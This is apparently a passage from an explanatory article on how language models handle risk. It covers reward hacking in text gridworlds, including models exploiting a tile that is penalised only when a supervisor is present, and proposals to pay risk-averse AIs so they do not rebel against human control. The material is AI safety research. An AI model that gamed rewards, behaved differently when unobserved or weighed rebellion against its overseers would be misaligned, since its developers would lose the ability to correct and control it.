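- Patterns from descriptions of risk-taking personalities changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never clearly changed behaviour in the games.
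- Patterns from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.
- Patterns from instructions for a particular game, such as to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both. However, only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities.

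Researchers could even combine patterns to make a model report more willingness to take risks while actually taking fewer. A questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how such a model will act.

The models didn't show the same attitude to risk in both games either. A pattern from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, although both involve deciding how far to push for more reward before a loss. Larger models may connect their self-descriptions to their behaviour more closely than these small ones, but Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test that.

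### Training with real termination

A language model can also learn from the consequences of its actions, like other reinforcement-learning agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. The model sees a map made of symbols and a list of possible moves, but the prompt doesn't explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers.

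In Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and the episode ends when it does either. Four larger models nearly solved the task without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using a method that runs several episodes from the same start and reinforces the actions in the better ones. Models of the three smallest sizes learned to walk into the water.

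They had apparently mistaken the water for the goal, and the rewards strengthened the mistake. Each step carries a 1-point penalty, so an agent that drowns after five steps loses far fewer points to step penalties than one that wanders for 50 without finding the goal. Negative rewards gave simpler agents the same incentive to end an episode early. At 14 billion parameters, the model learned to reach the goal in only one of three training runs.

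Two other environments showed how early competence can keep a model from learning what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, but the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present, and the designer wants the agent to avoid that tile at all times. The models learned to take the short route.

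A beginner that moved at random might stumble on the intended behaviour, but a language model can read the map and head straight for the nearest reward. Training then reinforces that strategy before the model has tried anything else. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Larger models narrowed the problem in places but didn't reliably remove it.
- Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, because the models never took the safe steps that deserved credit.
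- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no useful effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Training did work in Distributional Shift, where the agent must get around lava whose position changes. The reward there matched what the designer wanted, and the models found good routes often enough to learn from them.

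These failures show that a model can take a fatal action in a sequential task for reasons that questions about stated gambles would not reveal. In Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour, and in Island Navigation the models misread a symbol, so the failures don't show that the models like risk.

### Training models to be risk-averse in resources

Some researchers want to deliberately give models a particular attitude to risk. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. They worry that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, might try to escape human control. If the AI preferred a modest payment to a risky chance of enormous wealth, developers could pay it to cooperate. A failed rebellion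 would be a form of termination for such an AI, because it would lose all later payments.

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which gives an AI with wealth w the utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. With this value, the utility function ranks gambles in the same order as the entropic risk measure with β = 0.01, applied to dollars instead of the agent's return. The AI would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility cannot exceed 1, however much money it has.

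Suppose the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves it with nothing. Even if success would bring it the whole universe, the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. The AI also thinks that there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if:

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The smallest whole-dollar payment that meets this condition is $394, or about 10 cents a day as a continuing wage. Under the same terms, a risk-neutral AI would require almost the whole universe as payment.

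The target level of risk aversion lies between recklessness and extreme caution. An AI with a much higher α, and so much more risk aversion, would steal $10 with 99% certainty rather than accept a 51% chance of $394.

This differs from applying a risk measure to a language model's training reward, since a model that avoids rare toxic replies might still gamble with money. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to do better on the worst outcomes, to avoid harmful text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lets the user choose how risk-averse the trained model is.

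### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can afford to train an AI with real payments only if the payments are small, but the AI's attitude to risk has to hold when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* uses a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test whether it does. Models train on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then choose between a likely but modest payment, labelled "cooperate", and a less likely but astronomically large one, labelled "rebel".

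Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, cooperated in about 2% of the astronomical-stakes questions. Training on worked examples raised the rate to 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and activation steering raised it to 39%. An earlier workshop version reported 65% and 46% for the first two methods and mixed results for steering. The learned caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user.

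This is a large change but far from enough for a safeguard. If a model rebelled 30% of the time and each opportunity were independent, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 opportunities, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

The format of the question also matters. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, gave models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave as if the description were always present. The training used open-ended situations instead of the benchmark's menus of options. The researchers then changed the test so that the model had to act through a software tool, interpret words such as "likely", make the choice as part of a larger task, or divide a budget freely.

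The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the target action in 90% and 95% of these tests, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark's format. Without the menu, the format-trained models often put the whole budget on the gamble, because they had learned to be cautious only in the format they were trained on. But on two Gemma models, training on the format worked at least as well as character training, and the larger character-trained Gemma model turned down every favourable gamble in a test for excessive caution.

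### Objections to risk-averse AIs

One weakness is that a sufficiently powerful AI may be more confident of taking over than of receiving its payment. No payment will then be enough, because even unlimited wealth can't raise its utility above 1. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that developers could pay those AIs to reveal misalignment and help make later systems safe.

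Payment may also give a misaligned AI the means to rebel, and the training might strengthen its desire for resources. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a few cents a day adds little to the power of an AI that already runs companies or advises governments. They also expect AIs to want resources anyway, since resources help with almost any goal. They would therefore rather shape that desire than try to remove it.

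Paying for work that nobody can check is harder. A misaligned AI could be paid for safety research that looks good but has a hidden flaw. The proposed remedies are audits, criticism from other AIs, and delaying payment for years until people can judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $394 in the example grows to about $633. The AI must still believe that someone will be able to tell good work from bad and will keep the promise to pay.

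Training a model for one trait can also change others, and Thornley and MacAskill say researchers should test for this. Dhoot and colleagues provide some early evidence of such changes. All four of their models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, and other traits changed less consistently.

Other researchers have objected that risk-averse AIs might wait until they were strong enough to succeed, or be too cautious to accept a deal. A risk-neutral AI might instead make an early attempt that failed, which would give clear evidence of the danger. Thornley has replied that relying on such attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds. Developers could get similar evidence more safely by giving a risk-averse AI some money and seeing whether it ignores an instruction to donate it. This test works only if the AI trusts that it won't lose more by revealing its goals.

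### When nobody states the odds

When a model is tested on a described gamble, the tester has already identified the danger, listed the outcomes and put a probability on each. In a long task, the agent has to do this difficult work itself. A coding agent may answer every question about gambles correctly and still run a command that wipes a server, because it failed to recognize the command as dangerous.

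The agent also has to account for how small risks add up over many steps. A model might refuse the total risk if a tester described the whole task, yet accept each step when the steps come one at a time. None of the gamble tests above requires a model to track the total risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether their results predict risky behaviour by agents.

Risk aversion doesn't correct a mistaken estimate either. Suppose a misaligned AI believes a rebellion has a 95% chance of success, when the true chance is 5%, and believes humans are 90% likely to pay it. It will rebel no matter what they offer or how risk-averse it is. It could still pass every test that gives it the probabilities.
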